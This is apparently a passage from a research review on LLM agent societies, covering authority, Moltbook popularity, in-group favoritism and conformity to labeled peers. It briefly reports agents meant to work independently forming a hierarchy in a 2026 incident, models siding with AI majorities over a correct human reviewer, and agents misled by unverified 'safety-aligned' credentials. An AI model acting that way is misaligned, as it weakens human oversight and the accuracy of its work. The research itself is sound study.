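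Authority remained unequal throughout, and the agents that made the most suggestions had the most authority. The standardized coefficient for suggestions was 0.82 when all agents had the same skills, while accumulated payoffs and the complexity of an agent's speeches had little independent effect. Part of this result comes from how authority is measured, because an agent that makes no suggestions to others automatically scores zero.

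The measure also can't distinguish influence from prediction. Agents specialized early, so one that suggested its neighbor keep doing its usual work would appear to have authority even if the neighbor ignored it. Rerunning the rounds without the suggestions would show whether they changed what the neighbor did. Ji and colleagues' evidence of stability is that authority stayed unequally distributed from round to round, which could also happen if a different agent led each time.

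The agents' prompts also encouraged attention to status. One module made agents rate each action for the respect it showed and for any attempt to command, and others covered moral judgments and closeness to each villager. When the researchers removed these modules, average authority fell by 70% in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini and by 39% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Specialization hardly changed. (The results table gives identical figures for the first two models on every numerical measure, so they may not be separate results.)

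This is some of the best evidence that agents can divide up work without forming a ranking. But the lower average does not show that influence became more equal. Without the modules, agents also directed more of their suggestions at themselves, and the measure does not count those suggestions.

Both kinds of structure seem to have appeared in the 2026 Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently organized themselves into a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others.

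### Popularity on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets researchers look for leaders among thousands of agents outside a laboratory. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.60 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Comments were probably spread more evenly than upvotes, since *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

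The first quarter of agents to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the last quarter averaged 1.9. The medians were 21 and 1. This gap is consistent with reputation accumulating, where popular agents become more popular because others can see that they are popular. Price and colleagues caution that early agents also had more time to collect votes and faced less competition, and that they may have had more skilled owners or promotion from the site.

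*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between agents' follower counts and their karma, a score based on approval from other agents. The researchers conclude that agents choose to follow peers with a proven record. But a widely seen post can bring in both votes and followers, even if no agent looks at karma. Showing agents identical posts with randomly chosen karma scores would better test whether karma affects whom they follow.

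High totals also don't imply lasting leaders. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, built a separate network of comments and replies for each day and ranked agents by PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that themselves receive a lot. A few agents stood out each day, but not the same ones from day to day. This fits the extreme inequality in upvotes, because one popular post can put an account near the top of a 12-day total. One post received 886,840 upvotes, and 46% of the accounts Price and colleagues observed posted or commented only once.

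Moltbook's early weeks therefore show great inequality but little sign of a stable hierarchy. Both datasets end on February 8, 2026, less than two weeks after the site opened, so leaders may have emerged later.

Upvotes and comments measure attention, which may not change what anyone does. Li and colleagues compared the posts agents wrote before and after commenting on another agent's post, and found that the later ones were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones. Agents also did not move toward the kinds of posts that had earned them upvotes. By the standard of the four-agent example, even the most popular agents may have had almost no influence.

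It is also unclear how much of this behavior came from the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the study's data. One person with a hundred agents could make another account look popular even if no agent had come to trust it.

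Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. The software behind most of the agents activates them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, but a human can prompt them at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by the average interval. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

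The lower threshold probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability q each time, its expected score is √(1 − q). An agent that posts half the time it wakes would score about 0.71 and fall in the ambiguous middle group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three quarters of the time. Scores above 1 require another source of irregularity. That could be a human, but it could also be an outage, and the site was down for 44 hours during the study.

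Owners also influence agents that run unattended. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that humans write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. One configuration in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the instruction to "prefer commenting and responding over initiating new content." Price and colleagues found a sharp division between agents that commented widely and agents that attracted comments, with no overlap between the top 20 of each. Instructions like the one quoted could produce this apparent social hierarchy even if no agent responded to another's status.

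## Giving more to one's own group

Many language model agents give more to a peer who shares their group label, such as Blue or Gold. Unlike a title, such a label gives no reason to think that the peer knows something. Researchers dispute the cause. The agents may have something like a group identity, they may be copying what they have seen their group do, or they may be repeating the result of a famous experiment. The cause matters because hiding the labels would remove a bias that depends on seeing them, but not one that agents can rebuild from a record of who gave what to whom.

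### Dividing ten points

The usual test adapts Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys. Researchers assign agents at random to two groups with arbitrary names, then ask each agent to divide ten points between an insider, meaning a member of its own group, and an outsider. As in the human version that *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes, the agent knows nothing about the recipients except their groups. Favoritism is the difference in points:

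F = points to the insider − points to the outsider

An even split scores 0, giving 8 to the insider and 2 to the outsider scores 6, and giving everything to the insider scores 10. A negative score means the agent favored the outsider. Because the total is fixed, the task can't show whether an agent would accept a smaller total to widen its group's lead, as Tajfel's boys often did.

Messi Lee's *Toward a social psychology of AI* (2026) reports that agents, like people, give more to their own group in a task of this kind. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) points out that the agents in such studies choose only once, have never dealt with the recipients, and give up nothing.

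### Who receives the compliments

A second paper, *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026), followed agents over many encounters. Each simulation had 20 agents, half labeled Kappa and half Tilon. On each of 500 turns, a program paired one agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment its partner, cooperate, reply neutrally, gossip about a third agent, criticize or propose an alliance. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores, which started at 0.5. For example, a compliment raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, while a neutral reply changed nothing. Lee ran six models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 20 times in each of three conditions, for a total of 360 simulations.

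When the prompt hid the partner's label, average trust in insiders and outsiders differed by less than 0.008. When it showed the labels, trust in insiders was higher in all six models, by amounts ranging from 0.014 in OLMo 2 to 0.100 in Qwen3. Qwen3 was about 15 percentage points more likely to compliment an insider than an outsider, 16 points more likely to cooperate with one, and 30 points less likely to reply neutrally. Repeating the labels strengthened the effect but was not essential. When they appeared twice per turn instead of up to 21 times, 34% to 80% of the gap remained, depending on the model.

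Agents did not gossip or criticize more when they could see the labels, so an audit that only counts types of action would miss the bias. In Llama 3.1, showing the labels changed the share of each action by at most 0.6 points, but insiders received compliments 11.9 points more often than outsiders. An auditor who knows the groups can easily find the bias by counting actions toward insiders and outsiders separately. Finding it would be harder in a real system where nobody has listed the labels that agents might respond to.

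The trust gap can be explained without compounding, although Lee describes it as small differences compounding over 500 turns. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair met about 2.6 times on average. In Qwen3, an encounter with an insider raised trust by 0.054 more than one with an outsider. Over 2.6 encounters, that would produce a gap of 0.14, which is more than the observed 0.100. The observed gap may be smaller because scores could not exceed 1. The agents could see their trust scores, so a feedback loop is possible, but showing one would require longer runs.

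In the third condition, each agent could cooperate or propose an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. The gap shrank in all six models, although theories of human conflict predict more favoritism when resources are scarce. Lee also told agents that the groups were competitors and that cohesion could bring advantages. The gap shrank in four models, which Lee takes as evidence that the original bias did not come from models following an implied instruction. In three of those four, though, agents given this prompt gave compliments 98% to 99% of the time, which left almost no room to treat the groups differently.

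In all of these conditions a compliment was free, so the agents could favor insiders without giving anything up.

### Letting the agent keep points

Chen tested whether favoritism survives a cost, and separated the effect of the label from that of shared experience. The study covers fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, with about 4,400 small societies and 3.3 million model calls. In the main experiments, eight agents in two groups play ten rounds. In every round, each agent divides ten points between an insider and an outsider, and a log records who gave what to whom, with everyone's group. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions, with no memory of one decision when it makes the next. Chen compares decisions that differ in one respect:

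label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

history effect = F(label, history) − F(label, no history)

In one version of the task, the agent is told "you receive nothing either way." In the other, it can keep some or all of the points. The table shows the effect in both versions for some of the models.

| Model | Label effect, costless | History effect, costless | Label effect, can keep points | History effect, can keep points |
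|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when they could not keep points for themselves. When they could, the median effect among them fell from more than 6 points to about 2. The history effect mostly rose, reaching about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen.

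To find out why the label effect fell, Chen changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time. At first, 54% to 58% of decisions gave one recipient everything. Deleting the statement that the agent receives nothing cut that share to 25%, and adding the option to keep points cut it to zero. Chen suggests that a free choice between two recipients encourages the model to act out its membership. The label is the only difference between the recipients, so it is the only basis for preferring one. This also explains why history added so little in the costless version, since it can't add much when the label alone already sends nearly every point to the insider.

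Part of the fall is simple arithmetic, however. If an agent gives away G points in total and a share s of them goes to the insider, then

F = G(2s − 1)

If the insider's share s is 80%, the label effect is 6 for an agent that gives away ten points and 2.1 for one that gives away 3.5. The effect could therefore fall from 6 to about 2 without any change in how the agent divides points between the two groups. When Chen added the option to keep points, agents kept about four and the label effect was about 2.6, so the insider received roughly 4.3 of the six points given away, or 72%. GPT-4.1-mini's effect of 6.23 when it had to give away all ten points corresponds to a share of 81%. Much of the fall probably came from agents giving less, and only some of it from fairer division.

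The history effect has the same problem in reverse. In every OpenAI model except GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-6 Astra, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history and at most 2.8 with one. Giving away more points widens the gap between insider and outsider even if their shares stay the same. GPT-5.6 Terra's two effects add up to 10, so after ten rounds it gave everything to the insider. If it had previously kept most of its points and given the rest to the insider, its preference between the groups would not have changed. Comparing shares of the points given away would avoid this problem.

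Other tests give better evidence that history matters. Favoritism generally grew with the number of rounds. It was close to its maximum after two rounds in GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, but was still rising after ten in GPT-4.1 and o3. It also extended to labeled newcomers who had never dealt with anyone, and history increased GPT-4.1-mini's favoritism toward them by 3.49 points.

When Chen hid the labels but left the history in the prompt, many agents still favored insiders. They could recognize individuals because the history showed each peer's group. Chen then gave the two recipients new names that did not appear in the history. With labels still hidden, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. With labels visible, the new names made no difference in 11 of them. So an agent needs either a visible label or a name from the history to favor insiders. Chen presents this as a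 correction to Lee, but Lee had found no bias when labels were hidden. Lee called the bias invisible in the sense that auditors miss it when they ignore who receives each action.

### Scripted histories

To test what agents learn from a history, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted ones. In the first script, each group favors itself. In the second, everyone splits evenly. In the third, the agent's own group favors the other group. In the fourth, each group favors itself, but the insider in the test has been stingy to the agent and the outsider has been generous. The table shows favoritism when agents could keep points and the test hid the recipients' labels.

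| Model | Groups favor themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
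| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favoritism almost disappeared after a history of even splits, and it reversed in all eighteen models when the agent's own group had favored the other group. Changes in generosity cannot explain the reversal, because giving more or less only widens or narrows an existing gap.

The scripts also explain why GPT-6 Astra had seemed unbiased. In the live rounds it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Every agent in those societies ran Astra, so each saw almost only even splits and kept making them. When a script showed groups favoring themselves, Astra favored its own group by 5.61 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play but hardly responded to that script, though it did favor outsiders when its group did. An even split in a society of identical agents therefore doesn't show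 how the same model would behave among agents that already favor their own groups.

When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favored the stingy insider. Showing the labels during this test moved some mid-sized models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, back toward the insider.

Chen concludes that agents conform to the behavior they have seen in their group, use the group label to extend it to strangers, and disregard it for individuals whose record they can track. But repaying generosity is one of two other habits that could produce much of the same pattern. When each group favors itself, an agent receives more from insiders than from outsiders, and when its own group favors the other, it receives less from insiders. GPT-5.6 Terra scored −9.01 when its whole group favored outsiders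 and −8.85 when only the particular insider and outsider departed from the pattern, so the rest of the group's behavior made almost no difference for recipients it knew.

The other habit is consistency with one's own past decisions. Chen ran two further scripts, one showing agents only their own past decisions in favor of insiders and the other showing only everyone else's. Thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models favored insiders by at least 4.5 points after seeing only their own decisions, which can't be repayment or conformity to other agents. Astra was a clear exception, favoring insiders by 0.23 points after seeing its own decisions and by 4.96 after seeing the others'. "Conformity" describes Astra's behavior well, but many of the other models may partly be repeating themselves.

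### How much the wording matters

Chen repeated the main test with four wordings of the prompt. When agents could not keep points, replacing "group" with "team" raised the label effect to the maximum of 10 in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. When agents could keep points, the label effect stayed small under every wording, but rewriting the prompt as plain prose reduced the history effect from 3.77 to −0.10 in GPT-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 in GPT-4o. In the nine stronger models with a history effect, it stayed above 2 points under every wording.

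The setting also mattered. In GPT-4.1-mini, the history effect was 5.95 points with two agents per group and 3.49 with nine, probably because agents in larger groups had more trouble working out from the log who belonged to which group. When a group of three played with a group of nine, the effect was 5.8 points for the minority and 4.3 for the majority. In another experiment, printing each agent's wealth beside its name lowered GPT-4.1-mini's favoritism from 6.7 to 4.0.

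A single figure for a model's favoritism is therefore hard to apply to a deployed system. Most of Chen's figures also come from only four to eight societies per condition, although the largest effects are much larger than chance would produce.

### Betrayal and disgrace

If agents follow what their group does, mistreatment by the group should change how they treat it. Chen let societies play ten real rounds, then added five scripted ones in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Agents rated how strongly they identified with each group from 1 to 7. In all 15 OpenAI models, their own group's lead in these ratings fell by 3 to 9 points, so that agents identified less with their own group than with outsiders. In 12 of these models, gifts to uninvolved members of the group also fell sharply. Agents mostly kept the points for themselves instead of giving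 them to outsiders.

Chen then tried three remedies. In GPT-5.6 Terra, favoritism by round 30 was 2.3 points with no remedy, 6.1 after the offenders apologized, 6.9 after they returned the points, and 9.3 after the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 models. Chen argues that it worked because it signaled the group's norm. But the members who issued it had also gone along with the mistreatment, so it may instead have worked by repairing their individual reputations. The offenders still received almost nothing from the stronger models, whatever they did.

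Agents' statements about leaving poorly predicted their actions. When another group persecuted theirs and a neutral third group existed, no GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents said they would leave, but all of them left when they could do so by giving up three of their ten points. In undisturbed societies, no agents from 13 of the 15 models gave up points to leave.

When a member of the group cheated in a tournament, 14 of the 15 OpenAI models cut that member's points to zero, but 14 of the 15 changed their favoritism toward the other members by less than a point. Several models gave a cheater from their own group between 1 and 4.3 points more than an outsider who did the same thing, whereas people often judge the insider more harshly. Agents from 14 models nearly always gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 always did so, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12% of the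 time and Opus 5.5 never did.

When a winner shared a prize with the group, agents did not become more generous to the whole group either, except in the two smallest models. Chen had predicted that they would in all of them. Chen's explanation is that agents infer a norm from repeated behavior, not from a single act. That may be right, but Chen proposed it only after seeing the result.

### Changing groups

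In another experiment, Chen created three groups with unequal wealth and offered every agent the chance to switch groups with no change to its own wealth. Agents from eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never accepted, and at most 10% of agents from six others did. Poor agents did not move to richer groups, usually explaining that members of their own group had supported them.

An invitation from a richer group had much more effect on some models. All GPT-4o-mini agents and 93% of GPT-4o agents moved when invited, but no more than 3% did in six models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The Claude models almost never accepted. These differences may reflect how readily a model agrees to a direct request, because the free offer and the invitation involved the same move.

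Agents that changed groups, whether by choice or as scripted, soon favored their new group. When they divided points between a stranger from each group, 14 of the 15 models favored the one from the new group, and Terra did so by 9.8 points. Yet Terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 agents said they preferred their old group 79% to 89% of the time. Some models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, o3 and Astra, kept rewarding former group members who had been generous to them. Terra and the GPT-4 models instead gave more to members of the new group.

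### Do the agents have a group identity?

Lee argues that models absorb the dynamics of group identity from human writing and that a visible label activates these dynamics. Earlier evidence for this view came from the text models write rather than the decisions they make. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are" and found human-like favoritism toward the speaker's own group. Some agents in Lee's simulations also gave group membership as a reason. One Qwen3 agent explained a neutral reply by writing "Since we are from rival groups", although the instructions did not mention rivalry.

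Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) precisely define a bias tied to labels in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their model, h measures how much an agent agrees with an opinion it hears, with positive values meaning agreement. Agreement builds trust in the speaker and disagreement reduces it. A biased agent adds a fixed amount b to h when the speaker belongs to its group and subtracts b when the speaker does not. With h = 0.3 and b = 0.5, an insider who says something agreeable gains trust, while an outsider who says the same thing loses it. Caticha and colleagues found that a language model's trust in a speaker changed broadly as the unbiased rule predicts, moving in the predicted direction in 86% of 712 measurements. They assume the fixed bias b in order to study its consequences.

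Chen argues that agents have no such fixed attachment and only follow behavior they have observed. A third possibility is that they recognize the experiment. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the naming game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success. Barrie and Törnberg argue that models in such simulations may be reproducing published results from their training data.

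The three explanations predict different outcomes in Chen's tests:

| Test | Group identity | Copying observed behavior | Repeating Tajfel's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, costless | Favors insider | Even split | Favors insider | 3.8 to 9.6 points in twelve OpenAI models, 0 in Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
| Label only, can keep points | Favors insider | Even split | Unclear | Median of about 2 points in the same twelve |
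| History of even splits | Favors insider | Even split | Favors insider | 0 to 1.6 points |
| Own group favored the other | Favors insider | Favors outsider | Favors insider | −0.8 to −9.0 points |

The reversal in the last row is the strongest evidence against a fixed attachment. Agents' quick adoption of a new label also counts against an attachment that grows with time spent in a group. But the last two tests hid the recipients' labels, so they could not show how much a visible label would have added. The label could still have a small effect alongside a much larger effect of history. The second row suggests that it does, because most models favored the insider by a point or more even when there was no history, and so no behavior to copy.

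The reversal could still be consistent with a looser notion of identity, because an agent that would copy only its own group's habits still treats membership as important. Researchers could test this by scripting a history in which the agent's group gives equally to both groups and the other group favors itself, then seeing which practice the agent follows.

The imitation account fits the results well for tasks where agents gave up nothing by favoring their own group, since favoritism was greatest when the task most resembled the textbook version. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their naming game by arguing that an agent that recognizes the game still cannot tell which name the group will choose. That defense does not extend to dividing points between groups, because an agent that knows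 Tajfel's result knows exactly whom to favor. Flint Ashery and colleagues report a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. In informal tests, most models said they had based their choices on published research.

Chen replies that a model repeating Tajfel's result would not favor outsiders after watching its own group do so. This rules out simple repetition as an explanation of the scripted results, but not of the label effect in the costless task. The even splits by Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 don't settle the matter, since a model that recognizes the test might avoid the expected answer. Models may also have learned from human writing to repay generosity and follow local custom. Imitation would then explain the behavior's origin, but the agents would still behave that way in a real system.

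None of the three accounts predicts how Claude Opus 5.5 behaved. It copied its group's generosity toward outsiders but mostly did not copy favoritism toward insiders. Chen suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favor its own group. If so, a model can resist one kind of group bias while still following its group in other ways.

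## Whose answers an agent accepts when groups are labeled

An agent that accepts wrong answers more readily from its own group makes mistakes in its task, whereas giving its group extra points only leaves other agents with less. To measure favoritism in accepting answers, researchers write the peers' answers in advance and change only the group label beside a fixed wrong answer.

Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked the question again in a new conversation, after seven scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer without reasons. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, with the lines drawn as rows of equals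 signs.

One sentence in the system prompt assigned the model to a group, and each peer's group appeared beside its answer. The groups were based on color (Blue or Green), being AI or human, or model family. When groups were model families, the out-group was always "GPT models". In an in-group majority, all seven peers who answered wrongly shared the model's label, and in an out-group majority, none did. The baseline is the 13.3% conformity rate without labels.

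| Kind of group | Followed in-group majority | Followed out-group majority | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 9.1 |

On average, labeling peers as outsiders reduced a model's acceptance of their answers more than labeling them as insiders increased it. Color, the most arbitrary grouping, had the largest effect, and swapping Blue and Green changed the results by less than a point. If a model faced seven wrong peers on each of 1,000 questions it could answer correctly alone, changing their labels from the other color to its own would cause about 122 more mistakes.

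It isn't clear why color mattered most. The models may have recognized the experiment, since the prompt described it as a study and the design combines two of the best-known experiments in psychology. This is less of a concern for the other two kinds of group, but their labels could carry real information. An AI assistant may be more likely than a random person to know college chemistry, so following AI peers more often is partly defensible. For model families, though, a sensible model would have given the GPT majority more weight, because GPT models are usually stronger than models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, which made up two thirds of those tested.

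### Two results that did not reach significance

Same-family majorities raised conformity from 13.3% to 16.4%, almost exactly as much as same-color majorities did, but only the color result was statistically significant. The difference in significance comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which followed unlabeled majorities 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and conformed less whenever the prompt mentioned groups. Without that model, the family effect was 4.4 points and clearly significant.

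Dropping an awkward model after seeing the results is risky, and it is unnecessary if the in-group and out-group conditions are compared with each other. This comparison is better because their prompts contain the same sentence about groups and differ only in the peers' labels, whereas the unlabeled prompt lacks both the sentence and the labels. It gives a family gap of 9.5 points (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 12.1).

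The models clearly discounted every outside group except human majorities, whose rate of 11.8% was too close to 13.3% to tell the two apart. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to defer to people, or that models already assume unlabeled participants in a study are human. The second explanation fits better, because a model trained to defer to people should follow a human majority more than an AI one, and these models followed the AI majority more.

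### The comparison with people

The human figures come from *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990), which added groups to Asch's experiment. People conformed 58% of the time when the wrong majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to another. Soffer and colleagues compare these rates with 32%, which they treat as a baseline without groups, and conclude that the in-group effect is much smaller in models. But the 32% appears to be the average across the experiment's conditions, all of which included groups.

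The 58% and 8% also come from people who answered aloud. Abrams and colleagues found that when people answered privately, their own group influenced them less and the other group more, so the gap narrowed. Embarrassment may be one reason. *The line between conformity and resistance* (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014) reports that many who conformed in Asch's original study said they had not wanted to look foolish. The models' prompts did not indicate that peers would see their answers, so the private conditions are the fairer comparison. The 50-point gap among people who answered aloud is therefore not good evidence that models are less biased than people.

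Groups can influence people even when no one is watching. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) describes the theory that people trust their own group to provide valid information, especially when they are uncertain. This is closer to what a model might do than conforming because others are watching.

### A correct peer from the other group

A single correct ally made a large difference in Asch's experiment, but when there were no labels it barely changed the models' average conformity, which went from 13.3% to 14.1%. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models improved mostly as the right answer approached a majority, so they seemed to be counting votes more than weighing evidence. In models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, conformity was 11.5% with two allies among the seven peers, 6.0%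 with three and 2.9% with four.

When the prompt included labels, the effect of an ally depended on the ally's group. The table shows how often the models followed the wrong majority, averaged over the three kinds of group.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

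When an outsider gave the correct answer, the models were 4.6 points more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer. This may be because models are less likely to choose an answer when an outsider gives it, even if it is right. By the same logic, a correct insider should have helped the models resist an in-group majority, but it made no difference. The contrast in labels may also matter, because a lone outsider makes the group boundary more visible than seven identical labels would.

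Soffer and colleagues see a risk to human oversight in their results, but the evidence for it is weak. They imagine a human reviewer objecting to a change that several AI reviewers have approved, while an AI agent decides which comments to act on. In their study, when six AI peers were wrong and one human was right, the models followed the AI majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when all seven peers were AI and wrong. The difference was barely significant, with no correction for the study's many comparisons. It reversed when the models reasoned before answering, with the human ally lowering conformity from 8.1% to 6.9%.

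### Step-by-step reasoning

In the main experiments, the models had to answer immediately with a single letter. Asking them to explain their reasoning before answering halved conformity without labels, from 13.3% to 6.7%. With labels, they followed in-group majorities 8.1% of the time and out-group majorities 5.6% of the time.

Neither figure differs significantly from 6.7%, and Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralizes both in-group favoritism and the discount for outsiders. But the two figures differ significantly from each other, by 2.4 points, so reasoning removed about three quarters of the original 9.1-point gap. The remaining gap was 3.2 points for colors, 3.3 points for model families, and not significantly different from zero for AI and human peers.

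Reasoning also changed how the models responded to allies. A correct out-group ally no longer increased conformity to an in-group majority on average, and a correct in-group ally reduced conformity to an out-group majority from 5.6% to 3.9%.

Reasoning can reduce the bias, but Qu and colleagues found that it made models less likely to accept correct answers as well as wrong ones, an effect this experiment could not measure. Developers also limit reasoning to save money, which Soffer and colleagues point out could bring back the full bias. Reading a model's written reasoning would not necessarily reveal the bias, since a label may influence the model without being mentioned.

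### Safety credentials

To test whether information about trustworthiness would override group labels, the researchers replaced the groups with safety credentials. They described peers as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" in one version, and as "safety-audited" or "unaudited" in the other. They also varied what the prompt said about the model itself. The table shows how often the models followed a wrong majority when they had no ally, averaged over both versions.

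| The model's own status | Majority with credential | Majority without credential |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The safety credential had a larger effect than group membership. When the prompt left out the model's own status, peers with the credential misled the model three times as often as peers without it. Some distrust of peers without the credential is reasonable, because a model might expect an unaligned system to lie. But the credential is little evidence that a peer knows the answer to a chemistry question, and any peer able to add one sentence to the prompt could claim it.

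Sharing the majority's status also raised conformity, by 3.9 points when the majority had the credential and by 5.6 points when it did not. Soffer and colleagues say that models still followed outsiders less in both cases, but their figures only partly support this. Models without the credential followed credentialed majorities about as often as models of unstated status did. They followed them significantly less in the "safety-aligned" version but not in the "safety-audited" version.

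The study's highest rate, 35.8%, occurred when a credentialed model faced an incorrect majority that shared its credential and one correct peer that did not. A team that labels some members as less trustworthy may therefore ignore their corrections, and may even become more confident in the original mistake.

### When the outsiders are right

Every majority in these experiments was wrong, so the models' distrust of outsiders improved their accuracy. But an agent can resist a group without checking its answer. Suppose an agent disagrees with a unanimous group about a question with two options, and the group is wrong in 80% of such disagreements. An agent that gives way 4% of the time will be right in 78% of them, and one that gives way 16% of the time will be right in 70%. If the group is instead right in 80% of disagreements, the first agent will be right in only 22% and the second in 30%,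 so greater distrust lowers accuracy by as much as it raised it in the first case.

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when outsiders are right. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B one-sentence personas, such as a 35-year-old software engineer who values logical reasoning. Each agent then read the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. Similarity defined the groups, rather than an assigned label. The peers gave no reasons for their answers and appeared in random order.

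In the basic test, both peers were wrong but named different options. The researchers measured favoritism with what they call the tribe coefficient:

TC = P(agent adopts the similar peer's answer) − P(agent adopts the different peer's answer)

The coefficient generally grew as the two peers differed more in how similar they were to the agent. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic test, it rose from 4.3 to 20.8 percentage points in GPT-4o, from 1.0 to 20.3 in DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 35.5 in Qwen3-8B.

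Three further tests examined the cause. In one, the agent saw a single peer, and the researchers attributed the same wrong answer to either a similar or a different persona. GPT-4o adopted the answer 38.3% of the time from the similar peer and 30.8% of the time from the different one. Across all three models and six sets of questions, the gap ranged from 2.0 to 11.6 points and averaged about 5. The peer's identity affected how often agents adopted the same answer, but most of the peer's influence did not depend on identity.

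Another test hid the peers' personas and labeled every peer an anonymous agent, which reduced the tribe coefficient toward zero. This result is mainly a check on the method, since an agent that cannot tell which peer is similar cannot favor it. A sizable remaining preference would have pointed to a flaw in the experiment. Lei and colleagues, however, treat the result as confirmation that identity causes the bias.

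In the most informative test, one of the two peers was correct, so siding with the group could mean accepting a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro when one peer's persona was almost the same as the agent's and the other's was completely unrelated.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the different peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
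| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

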